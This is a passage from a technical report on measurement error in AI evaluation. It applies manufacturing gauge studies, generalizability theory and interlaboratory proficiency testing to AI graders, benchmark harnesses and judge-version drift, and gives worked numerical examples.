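Averaging 16 grades from GPT-5 left its bias unchanged and reduced its typical error by about a tenth. Removing the bias as well would still leave an error of $\sqrt{2.01^2 - 0.98^2} \approx 1.75$ points. Little of that error is random after 16 grades, so most of it comes from GPT-5 repeatedly grading some proofs too generously and others too harshly.

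Changing the grading procedure had a larger effect. Ospanov and colleagues designed a method in which the model first argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly judges which argument is fairest. The method cut Gemini 3 Pro's bias from about +1.4 to +0.3 and Kimi K2.5's from about +2.2 to +0.2, but it changed Qwen3.5-27B from too generous to too strict.

With the marking scheme, the AI graders' marks correlated more with one another (0.64 on average) than with the experts' (0.50). Someone who checked one AI grader against another would therefore tend to overestimate how accurate both were.

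### When the grader changes

A company that hosts a grader can retrain or replace it. An evaluator that grades some systems before the change and others afterward has in effect used two different graders.

This happened with Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). HELM used it too, but kept each model's original results when Jigsaw updated the service.

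When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the stored outputs of its 37 models (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). On HELM's main toxicity measure, the results changed for 13 models and produced 24 changes in the ranking, so at least 11 models moved although their own results had stayed the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when the share of its outputs rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The newer version of Perspective usually gave lower toxicity scores, so the old ranking had tended to penalise models that joined early.

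*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Using it for both is circular. If Perspective misses a kind of abuse, the filter leaves it in the training data, and the grader then misses it in the model's output. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention, so an answer that turned abusive after that point could still pass.

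Perspective will stay online until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat Pozzobon and colleagues' check. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study its behaviour.

More recent studies mostly compare known versions of a grader rather than detecting unannounced changes. Yang and colleagues found accuracy differences of at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases of MiniMax's hosted models, none statistically significant.

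Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found much larger effects when they had downloadable models and their successors score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list defects, so someone who read only its comments might not have noticed the change in scoring.

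If a new grader shifts every score by a similar amount, the evaluator can adjust the old scores to match. If it ranks the outputs differently, the evaluator has to regrade the old ones. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 gradings to find out which has happened. A changed ranking may be an improvement, as with the new Qwen and Gemma models, which separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors.

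A grader's agreement with people can also fall even when the grader stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and notes that changes in users' behaviour or in the cases they bring can cause it.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of outputs and regrading it whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If those scores change, the grader has changed, and the evaluator should regrade everything. This would have caught the Perspective updates, but not the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes. Detecting that drift requires people to label some of the new cases.

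### How human graders compare

People are the usual alternative to AI graders, but they are slower and more expensive, and they also make mistakes. In the olympiad study, the two experts initially gave the same grade to only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one point on 85%. Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters favoured candidates with skills like their own, and note that human annotators sometimes share AI graders' biases about length and order.

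On some tasks, AI graders do about as well as individual people. Yang and colleagues compared the two using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 200 answers to technical questions, the best AI grader scored 0.62 against the human labels, compared with a human benchmark of 0.56. On PandaLM, a broader set of paired answers, the AI grader scored 0.75 and people scored 0.92. The AI grader compared well with people on the technical questions partly because people agreed so little about them.

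Expert graders still did better on the olympiad proofs. The two experts typically disagreed by 1.1 points, while the best AI grader in the table was typically off by about 1.8. The experts' average scores differed by only 0.08 points, far less than most of the AI graders' biases.

Human graders' individual biases can partly cancel out when an evaluator hires several people, but laboratories that use the same AI grader all get the same biases. An AI grader's biases are easier to measure, though, because an evaluator can have it grade the same answer again with the order reversed or with padding added, and the first grading won't affect the second. Comparing GPT-5's grades with experts' grades on just 48 solutions was enough to show that GPT-5's were about a point too high. An evaluator could subtract that point, but the correction would hold only for similar proofs and the same prompt, because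 without the marking scheme GPT-5's grades were half a point too low.

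## Gauge studies: how much of a score's variation comes from the evaluator

Manufacturers routinely use gauge repeatability and reproducibility studies, or gauge studies, to find out how much of the variation in their measurements comes from the measurement process. Several operators measure the same parts several times, and an analyst divides the variation among the parts, the operators and the repeats. An AI evaluator can be studied the same way, with graders or harnesses in place of the operators.

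### The factory version

*Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011) traces gauge studies to General Motors in the 1960s. In 1989 the method passed to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), whose manual is still the usual reference. AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010) calls for about ten parts that cover the factory's normal range of production. Typically, three operators measure every part three times in random order, without knowing which part they are holding or what the others recorded.

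The model for operator $j$'s measurement of part $i$ on repeat $k$ is

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + P_i + O_j + (PO)_{ij} + E_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $P_i$ is the part's difference from it, and $O_j$ is the operator's tendency to read high or low. The interaction $(PO)_{ij}$ is how much that tendency differs on this part, and the residual $E_{ijk}$ changes from repeat to repeat.

Analysis of variance gives each term a mean square, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. With $p$ parts, $o$ operators and $r$ repeats, the estimated variances are

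$$\hat\sigma^2_E = MS_E, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{PO} = \frac{MS_{PO}-MS_E}{r}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_O = \frac{MS_O-MS_{PO}}{pr}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_P = \frac{MS_P-MS_{PO}}{or}$$

The subtractions are there because averages differ a little by chance even when the operators are equally good. The analyst replaces any negative estimate with zero.

The variance due to measurement is $\hat\sigma^2_E + \hat\sigma^2_O + \hat\sigma^2_{PO}$. AIAG takes its square root and expresses it as a percentage of the total standard deviation. Under 10% is generally acceptable, 10% to 30% may be acceptable depending on the use and the cost, and over 30% is unacceptable. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives the same limits as shares of variance, 1% and 9%. The two scales are easy to confuse. In AIAG's example, measurement accounts for 27.9% of the standard deviation but only 7.8% of the variance.

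These limits are conventions, and AIAG warns against using them as the only test. For instance, a supplier can lower the percentage by choosing parts that vary more than usual. Wheeler's criteria are much more lenient. By Minitab's comparison, a gauge at 45% would still be in the top class, because Wheeler aims to detect shifts in a factory's average output, which needs less precision than meeting tight tolerances.

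The estimates are also rough. AIAG's example has three operators, and the 90% limits on the standard deviation between them are 0.129 and 1.001. If the variation between parts is held at its estimate, the limits for the whole gauge, which the sample report calls acceptable, correspond to 22% and 70% of the total standard deviation.

"Reproducibility" has two meanings in this literature. In a gauge study, it covers variation from the operators and from the interaction between operators and parts, but not variation between repeats (JMP, *About the Gauge R&R Method*, 2026). In ISO 5725, the international standard on measurement precision, the reproducibility variance is the variance between laboratories plus the variance within them, which is called the repeatability variance. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships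 via Interlaboratory Studies*, analysed five laboratories' measurements of protein in rats' lung fluid. The variance was 0.025 between laboratories and 0.086 within them. A gauge study that treated the laboratories as operators would report a reproducibility variance of 0.025, while under ISO 5725 it would be 0.111.

### Parts, operators and repeats in AI evaluation

SAS's *Terminology* allows an operator to be a person or any other condition that affects the measurement, such as a set-up procedure. In AI evaluation, the operators can be graders, prompts or harnesses, the parts can be stored outputs or whole models, and the repeats are reruns.

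The choice of parts determines what the residual measures. If the parts are stored answers that several graders regrade, the residual is the graders' own inconsistency. If the parts are models that generate a new answer each time, the residual also includes the models' randomness. AIAG's procedure assumes that parts don't change during the study, which is true of a stored answer but not of an agent that may approach a task differently on every run.

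An automatic evaluator with a single configuration has no operators to compare. Likewise, AIAG notes that if the same equipment handles and measures every part in a factory, the reproducibility component is zero and the study can measure only repeatability. A study has to include at least two harnesses to measure how much the harness affects scores.

### A worked example

Suppose three AI graders each score four stored answers from 0 to 10, and do so twice.

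| Answer | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9 | 8, 8 | 6, 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7, 7 | 8, 6 | 4, 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Each grader repeats its score exactly on three of the four answers, so each looks fairly consistent. But C is 1.5 points stricter than the others, and the graders rank the answers differently. A scores answer 2 higher than answer 3 by three points, while C scores it lower by one point.

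The squared deviations of the answers' averages from 5.5 add up to 13. Each answer has six scores, so the sum of squares for answers is 78. The same calculation for the graders, with eight scores each, gives 12. The interaction is measured by how far each grader-answer pair's average falls from the value predicted by the row and column averages. Grader A's predicted score for answer 3 is 5.5 (the answer's average of 5, plus 0.5 because A is half a point more generous than average), but A's actual average is 4, a deviation of −1.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 6, and with two scores per pair the sum of squares is 12. Three pairs of repeats differ by two points, and each adds 2 to the residual sum of squares.

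| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 78 | 3 | 26 | (26 − 2)/6 = 4.00 | 69.6% |
| Graders | 12 | 2 | 6 | (6 − 2)/8 = 0.50 | 8.7% |
| Grader × answer | 12 | 6 | 2 | (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 | 13.0% |
| Repeats | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.7% |

The evaluator accounts for 1.75 of the total variance of 5.75, or 30.4%. On the standard-deviation scale that is 55%, so the evaluator fails by AIAG's limits. AIAG also calls for a gauge to distinguish at least five categories of part. It calculates the number of categories as 1.41 times the ratio of the parts' standard deviation to the gauge's, rounded down. Here the result is two, so a single score from one of these graders can separate good answers from bad ones but can't make much finer distinctions.

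Averaging three scores per answer from one grader shrinks only the repeat variance and lowers the evaluator's figure from 55% to 51%. Averaging one score per answer from each of three graders takes the same number of calls but shrinks all three error variances, which lowers the figure to 36%. A real study would need more answers and graders than this, for the reason AIAG's wide limits illustrate.

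### Where the variation comes from in real pipelines

Solomon Messing ran studies of this kind for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. One used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three AI judges graded every answer with up to five wordings of the grading prompt and eight repeats.

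Messing's shares describe the uncertainty in the benchmark's average score. Variation between items therefore counts as error, because a different sample of items would have produced a different average, whereas in a gauge study variation between parts is what the gauge is supposed to detect. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Differences between items within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, and judges' differing reactions to the prompt wording 12.4%. Variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%, because it averages out over so many gradings.

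The pattern was different on MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge. Items within subject categories accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and the three prompt terms together for only 2.7%. But Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that lacked an instruction to give an answer letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the analyst accepts as valid. This also suggests that gauge studies can help find faults, since a defect in one of several templates or harnesses shows up as a large variance between them.

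Messing's study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 treated harnesses as the operators and covered 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. Errors specific to each pairing of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

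For AILuminate, using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the average by 49% compared with a baseline of one prompt and one judge, but would take nine times as many evaluations. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, would take 120 times as many as the baseline and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

### Running the same evaluation again

Repeats matter more when each score comes from a single run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, 23 times in the same configuration. The best run passed 73 of the 95 tasks (76.8%) and the worst passed 55 (57.9%). The mean was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

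The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. If two equally good models were each run once with this much noise, their scores would differ by more than about 15 points one time in twenty.

If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation of a run's score would be $\sqrt{0.694 \times 0.306/95}$, or 4.7 points. It would be lower if some tasks nearly always passed and others nearly always failed, as one would expect when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Allowing for the uncertainty in 23 runs, the observed spread means that either many tasks have close to an even chance of passing or something moves many verdicts together within a run.

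Some of this variation may come from the agent, since it started afresh each time. But the grader is also unusually variable. For every task, one AI call writes a new list of criteria and another judges the agent's work against it, so the grader can apply different standards to the same behaviour in two runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two causes. To do so, they would have to regrade stored runs, once with fixed criteria and once with new ones.

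*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) isolated the grader by running three judge models three times each on the same outputs. It measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges decided whether summaries matched their source articles, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

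Turning off random sampling can make a grader almost perfectly repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it didn't make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% accuracy in a single run with sampling and 79.2% without it. The majority verdict of three sampled runs was 80.6% accurate.

Some graders are much more consistent. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports alphas above 0.70 on nearly all its measures of agents' work, and 0.93 for how efficiently an agent carried out its task. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge ten times on 200 examples per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the full spread of scores, but about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models. The scores can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but can't rank them precisely.

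### What run-to-run consistency hides

A grader can score consistently and still give different scores from other, equally reasonable graders. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters, extends the gauge study to several kinds of "operator" at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies it to AI ratings of 120 requests written by language learners. Three models each rated every request five times with each of four prompts, for 7,200 ratings in all. The data are simulated, so the example shows how the method works but not how large these errors are in practice.

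For any one combination of model and prompt, alpha across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. The variances behind those figures were:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 |
| Request × prompt | 0.052 |
| Request × model | 0.154 |
| Request × prompt × model | 0.072 |
| Runs and residual | 0.108 |

(The table omits overall differences in strictness, which don't affect the ranking.) When one model rates the requests repeatedly with one prompt, its peculiar opinions about particular requests recur every time, so they look like real differences between the requests. The run-to-run reliability therefore counts all the interactions as signal:

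$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.93$$

If the question is whether another acceptable model and prompt would rank the requests in the same way, only the first variance is signal. The generalizability coefficient for $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_q n_m n_r}}$$

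where the variances appear in the same order as in the table. With one of each, $G$ is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, while one run from each of three models raises it to 0.87 with fewer calls. If scores have to meet a fixed pass mark, differences in strictness count as well, and the corresponding coefficient for a single call is 0.67.

The coefficient also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. With four prompts and three models, the same ratings give 0.93 if the models stand for any capable grader, and 0.98 if the evaluator only wants to describe how these three models judge. A certifier that always uses the same panel could fairly report the higher figure, but that figure does not measure whether another certifier's panel would agree.

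### A fault that every operator shares

In the gauge model, $O_j$ is an operator's difference from the other operators, so an error they all make goes into $\mu$ and changes none of the mean squares. If three operators use the same badly set gauge, it will pass the study as easily as an accurate one.

A shared error that varies from part to part can even make the result look better. Suppose all three graders in the worked example prefer long answers, which adds a variance of 2 unrelated to quality. The analysis counts this as real differences between answers, so the answers' variance appears to be 6 instead of 4. The evaluator's measured share of the standard deviation falls from 55% to 48%, but its true share, counting the length preference as error, rises to 70%.

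The tutorial's simulated AI ratings deliberately included a fault of this sort: for each standard deviation of length, they rose 0.23 points more than human ratings did. The reliability calculations did not reveal the fault. Neither did the usual checks against human ratings, because the averaged AI ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with them. The fault appeared only in a test of whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with length.

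Software graders that apply fixed rules are an extreme case because they always give the same verdict on the same answer. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader checks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. It would reject the right answer on every run in every laboratory that used it. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 tasks from BFCL v4, another benchmark with rule-based grading, and the experts disagreed with 40 of its verdicts. The team was introducing a rival benchmark, but the flight example is easy to check by hand.

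Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapted the gauge study to find individual verdicts that a panel of AI graders may have got wrong. Their risk score, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, rises when the panel is undecided, when a grader's confidence differs from what the other graders' responses predict, and when changes such as swapping the order of two answers alter the result. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, the majority verdict of a five-grader panel was wrong 37% of the time. Among the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, it was still wrong 24% of the time. The score is useful for deciding which verdicts people should review first, but many verdicts with low scores are still wrong.

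### Bias and linearity studies

NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* treats bias separately from variability, and measuring it requires parts whose true values somebody already knows.

In AIAG's bias study, one operator measures such a part at least ten times, and the analyst tests whether the average differs from the known value. In one example, 15 readings of a part with a reference value of 6.00 averaged 6.0067. The 95% interval for the bias was −0.11 to +0.12, so there was no sign of bias. A very noisy gauge would pass this test too easily, because its interval would be wide enough to include zero even if the bias were large. AIAG therefore wants the analyst to check repeatability first.

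A linearity study repeats the exercise with at least five parts across the gauge's range, to see whether the bias changes with size. In AIAG's example, each of five parts has twelve readings:

| Known value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +0.49 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.29 | −0.62 |

The gauge reads high on small parts and low on large ones. The average bias over all 60 readings is only −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero in JMP's analysis of the same data, so a study based only on the average would have passed this gauge.

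AI graders with constant error rates have the same fault. With the SWE-Bench Pro error rates used earlier, the grader overstates weak systems and understates strong ones. An evaluator who checked it only on a system with a true success rate of about 26%, where the two kinds of error roughly cancel, might find no bias. The check has to include systems, or sets of outputs, at several known levels of quality.

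A gauge can also change over time. In a stability study, operators measure one master part on a schedule and plot the results. In AIAG's example, they took five readings every shift for four weeks. They don't need to know the part's true value, because they are only checking whether the readings change. The equivalent for an AI grader is to regrade a fixed set of outputs, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend.

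Known values are harder to get for AI outputs than for metal parts, which a laboratory can measure with a better instrument. If no traceable standard exists, AIAG allows the analyst to measure an ordinary part at least ten times in the tool room and use the average as the reference. The nearest AI equivalent is to average the grades from a stronger, more expensive model. This would reveal errors that only the cheaper grader makes, but any bias the two models share would also affect the reference value.

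## Interlaboratory comparison and proficiency testing of evaluators

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing independently and compare results. Proficiency testing uses such a comparison to check whether each laboratory measures well enough. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories when a suitable scheme exists.

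### How a round works

An organiser prepares identical items, such as bottles filled from one well-mixed batch of water containing lead. The organiser tests a few bottles to check that they are alike and that the lead content won't change in the post. Each laboratory measures its bottle with its ordinary method, without consulting the others, and reports a result, usually with an uncertainty.

The organiser compares every result with an assigned value. This can be a reference value, established independently of the participants, or a consensus value, computed from their results. A consensus value is usually a median or another average that a few extreme results barely affect. It costs almost nothing to obtain, and it is sometimes the only option because no reference value exists.

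A laboratory with a bad score has to find the cause and fix it. Organisers repeat the exercise regularly, so the laboratory soon learns whether the fix worked.

In AI evaluation, each evaluator could be given stored outputs to grade or a fixed version of a model to test. Stored outputs are easier to keep identical, because a company can change a hosted model between participants' tests. But they test only the grading, so a fault like the GSM8K colon, which cut answers short before grading, would go unnoticed.

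### The z score and the En score

The most common score is

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

where $x$ is the participant's result and $x_{pt}$ the assigned value. The organiser chooses $\sigma_{pt}$, the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, according to how much disagreement users of the results can tolerate. Under ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, a z score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning signal, and 3 or more is an action signal, meaning that the laboratory should investigate.

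If a laboratory has no bias and its random errors have a standard deviation of exactly $\sigma_{pt}$, it will get at least a warning in 4.6% of rounds and an action signal in 0.3%. In a round with 20 such laboratories, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets a warning, so a single warning is weak evidence of a fault.

The En score also uses the uncertainties that the laboratories report:

$$E_n = \frac{x - x_{ref}}{\sqrt{U_x^2 + U_{ref}^2}}$$

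Each $U$ is an expanded uncertainty, roughly half the width of a 95% interval. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory, and a score outside that range requires action.

The two scores can disagree. The extraction rule that missed bracketed letters turned a true score of 80 into 75, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points. If the reference value is exact, a single run that scores 75 has an uncertainty of 6 and an En score of −0.8, which is satisfactory. A hundred-run average of 75 has an uncertainty of 0.6 and an En score of −8.3. With a $\sigma_{pt}$ of 2.5, the z score is −2 in both cases. The z score measures whether the result is close enough to be useful, and the En score measures whether the laboratory's stated uncertainty accounts for its error. Published intervals for AI scores often cover only variation from reruns or question sampling, so many would probably fail an En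 test.

### Youden plots

A laboratory can't tell from a bad z score what went wrong. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed sending each laboratory two similar items, A and B, and plotting one point per laboratory, with its result for A on the horizontal axis and its result for B on the vertical. Lines through the two medians divide the plot into quarters. If the laboratories made only random errors, the points would fall about equally in all four. Laboratories with systematic errors tend to read high on both items or low on both, so their points stretch along a 45-degree line.

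Suppose a laboratory reads 5 points above the median on A and 3 above it on B. The average, +4, estimates its systematic error, and the remainders, +1 and −1, estimate its random error. On the plot, systematic error appears as distance along the 45-degree line and random error as distance away from it.

The same idea gives variances for the whole group. Let $S$ be the sum of a laboratory's two deviations and $D$ their difference. If systematic errors have variance $\sigma_L^2$ across laboratories and random errors have variance $\sigma_r^2$, then

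$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = 2\sigma_r^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(S) = 4\sigma_L^2 + 2\sigma_r^2, \qquad \sigma_L^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S) - \mathrm{Var}(D)}{4}$$

This separates the variance between laboratories from the variance within them, as a gauge study does, with only two measurements per laboratory.

The method assumes that a laboratory's systematic error is the same on both items, but an AI evaluator's error often differs between systems. The GSM8K colon lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by 5.1 points and Smaug's by 21.1. If those two models were items A and B, the average error would be −13.1, with remainders of +8 and −8. The point would lie far from the 45-degree line, and an analyst would mistake the 8-point remainders for random error, although a rerun would give nearly the same scores. An organiser can avoid this mistake by asking every participant to test each system at least twice.

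### When most participants share the fault

Suppose six evaluators test a model whose true score is 70. Five of them use the same harness, which reads 8 points high, and the sixth uses a different harness without the fault. The organiser sets $\sigma_{pt}$ at 2.5. Ignoring random error, the results are:

| Evaluator | Reported score | z with a consensus value of 78 | z with a reference value of 70 |
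|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 78 | 0 | +3.2 |
| 6 | 70 | −3.2 | 0 |

If the organiser scores evaluators against the consensus value, it sends an action signal to the only evaluator that is right. If that evaluator's staff then adjust their harness until it agrees with the others, all the evaluators will report the same wrong score in the next round.

Using the mean instead of the median would move the consensus value to 76.7 and the sixth evaluator's z score to −2.7, which is only a warning but still the worst score in the round. Medians and similar averages protect the consensus from a minority of bad results, but they don't help here because the minority is correct.

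A Youden plot wouldn't show which evaluators are wrong. If a second model has a true score of 50, five evaluators' points coincide at (78, 58) and the sixth's lies at (70, 50), on a 45-degree line from the others. The difference between the evaluators is clearly systematic, but the plot would look the same if the true scores were 78 and 58 and the sixth evaluator read 8 points low.

The outcome depends on how many participants use the faulty harness:

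| Evaluators with the fault | Consensus value (median) | Who gets an action signal | Who would get one with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 70 | The faulty ones | The faulty ones |
| 3 | 74 | Nobody | The faulty ones |
| 4 or 5 | 78 | The correct ones | The faulty ones |
| 6 | 78 | Nobody | All six |

With three evaluators on each side, every z score is either +1.6 or −1.6, so all six pass even though three of them are off by 8 points. An organiser who looked only at the z scores would miss the two clusters in the raw results and would not ask what caused them.

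The organiser can at least ask which harness, version and items each participant used, and count the five as one. That leaves two results, 78 and 70, and the organiser can't tell which is right without more work. Medical testing schemes often sort laboratories by instrument and score each one against its group. This is reasonable if the test material affects instruments differently from real samples, but here it would give all six evaluators a z score of 0. With a reference value, the organiser can identify the faulty evaluators in every row, provided that whoever established the value didn't use the same harness.

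### Different scores without an error

Two laboratories can also disagree because they measured different things. If one reports all the lead in a water sample and the other only the dissolved lead, both can be right. The quantity intended to be measured is called the measurand, and an organiser has to define it precisely enough that every participant measures the same one.

In 2023, "MMLU score" was not a close enough definition. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test on eight models to explain why LLaMA-65B's two scores were 15 points apart. Four of the eight were:

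| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM had the model write an answer and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. The lm-eval version compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with the letter and the text after it.

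HELM's scores for the eight models differed from the original code's by an average of 0.8 points, while lm-eval's differed by 8.1. Because lm-eval lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, its average score was only 2.1 points below the original code's. Falcon-40B ranked first under lm-eval but below both of the larger LLaMA models under HELM and the original code.

All three versions did what their programmers intended, so it is hard to call any of them wrong. Contributors then rewrote the lm-eval test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring its leaderboard. Once evaluators agree on exactly what to measure, a difference between two harnesses points to a fault in one of them. But agreement also removes a different way of asking the questions, which might have been worth keeping under another name.

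The problem hasn't gone away. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through lm-eval, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings: no solved examples, no random sampling and 300 questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the scores were 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, HELM gave 91.0% and Inspect 68.3%. (The lm-eval version had no BBQ test.)

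If this were a proficiency test with the median as the assigned value and a $\sigma_{pt}$ of 2.5, lm-eval would get a z score of −6.3. But Li and colleagues warn that the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-eval compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM ranks the question and answer joined together. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the sets may differ. By a rough calculation, different draws could explain a gap of about 8 points between two packages, so most of the spread must have another cause. Li and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the prompt, answer format and scoring without rewriting the tests in all three packages.

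Their main experiment used a single harness and changed its settings. Three small models took each test under up to 48 combinations of prompt wording, number of solved examples, sampling randomness and scoring method. For every pair of models, Li and colleagues counted how often the order went against the majority of the settings. A value of 50% would mean that each model won half the time. The largest values for any pair were:

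| Test | All settings | Only settings that score written answers | Only settings that score probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| BBQ | 44% | 25% | 8% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 29% | 36% | 17% |

Scoring written answers and scoring probabilities measure different things. On TruthfulQA, mixing them accounts for part of the disagreement, and the ranking never changed across the settings that scored only probabilities. On ToxiGen, using a single scoring method didn't reduce the disagreement. The last column covers only 12 settings per test, all without random sampling, so comparing it with the other two columns isn't entirely fair.

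Better models may be less sensitive to some of these choices. When the team tested larger models from two of the three families under four settings, scores varied by less than 7 points on ToxiGen and XSTest, but still varied by 28 to 63 points on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

The same study also reports plain errors. An audit of Li and colleagues' own harness found eight issues, the most important of which cut off long prompts. One score moved by 51 points after the fixes. This was an evaluator error, because the harness was not doing what the team had specified. Comparing letters rather than full answers is not an error, as long as each package's documentation is clear about which it does. Both the error and the difference in method can mislead someone choosing a model, since the resulting scores are all labelled "TruthfulQA".

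### Rerunning the same test

Differences remain even when two groups use the same harness and instructions. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared the results with HELM's published records. They matched questions using a hash of the full prompt and correct answer, then checked whether each question received the same score both times.

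Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three all involved Entity Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but they had no examples in common. HELM picks examples at random with a fixed seed, which should give the same selection every time. However, a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different examples. Anyone who matched the results by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

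The largest disagreement among the other 39 was on a reasoning test, where Pythia's published answers were all blank and scored zero. The original run used an outside provider, which returned every answer with a line break at the start. HELM treated that line break as the end of the answer. In the rerun, which used local software, the answers were not blank and some were correct.

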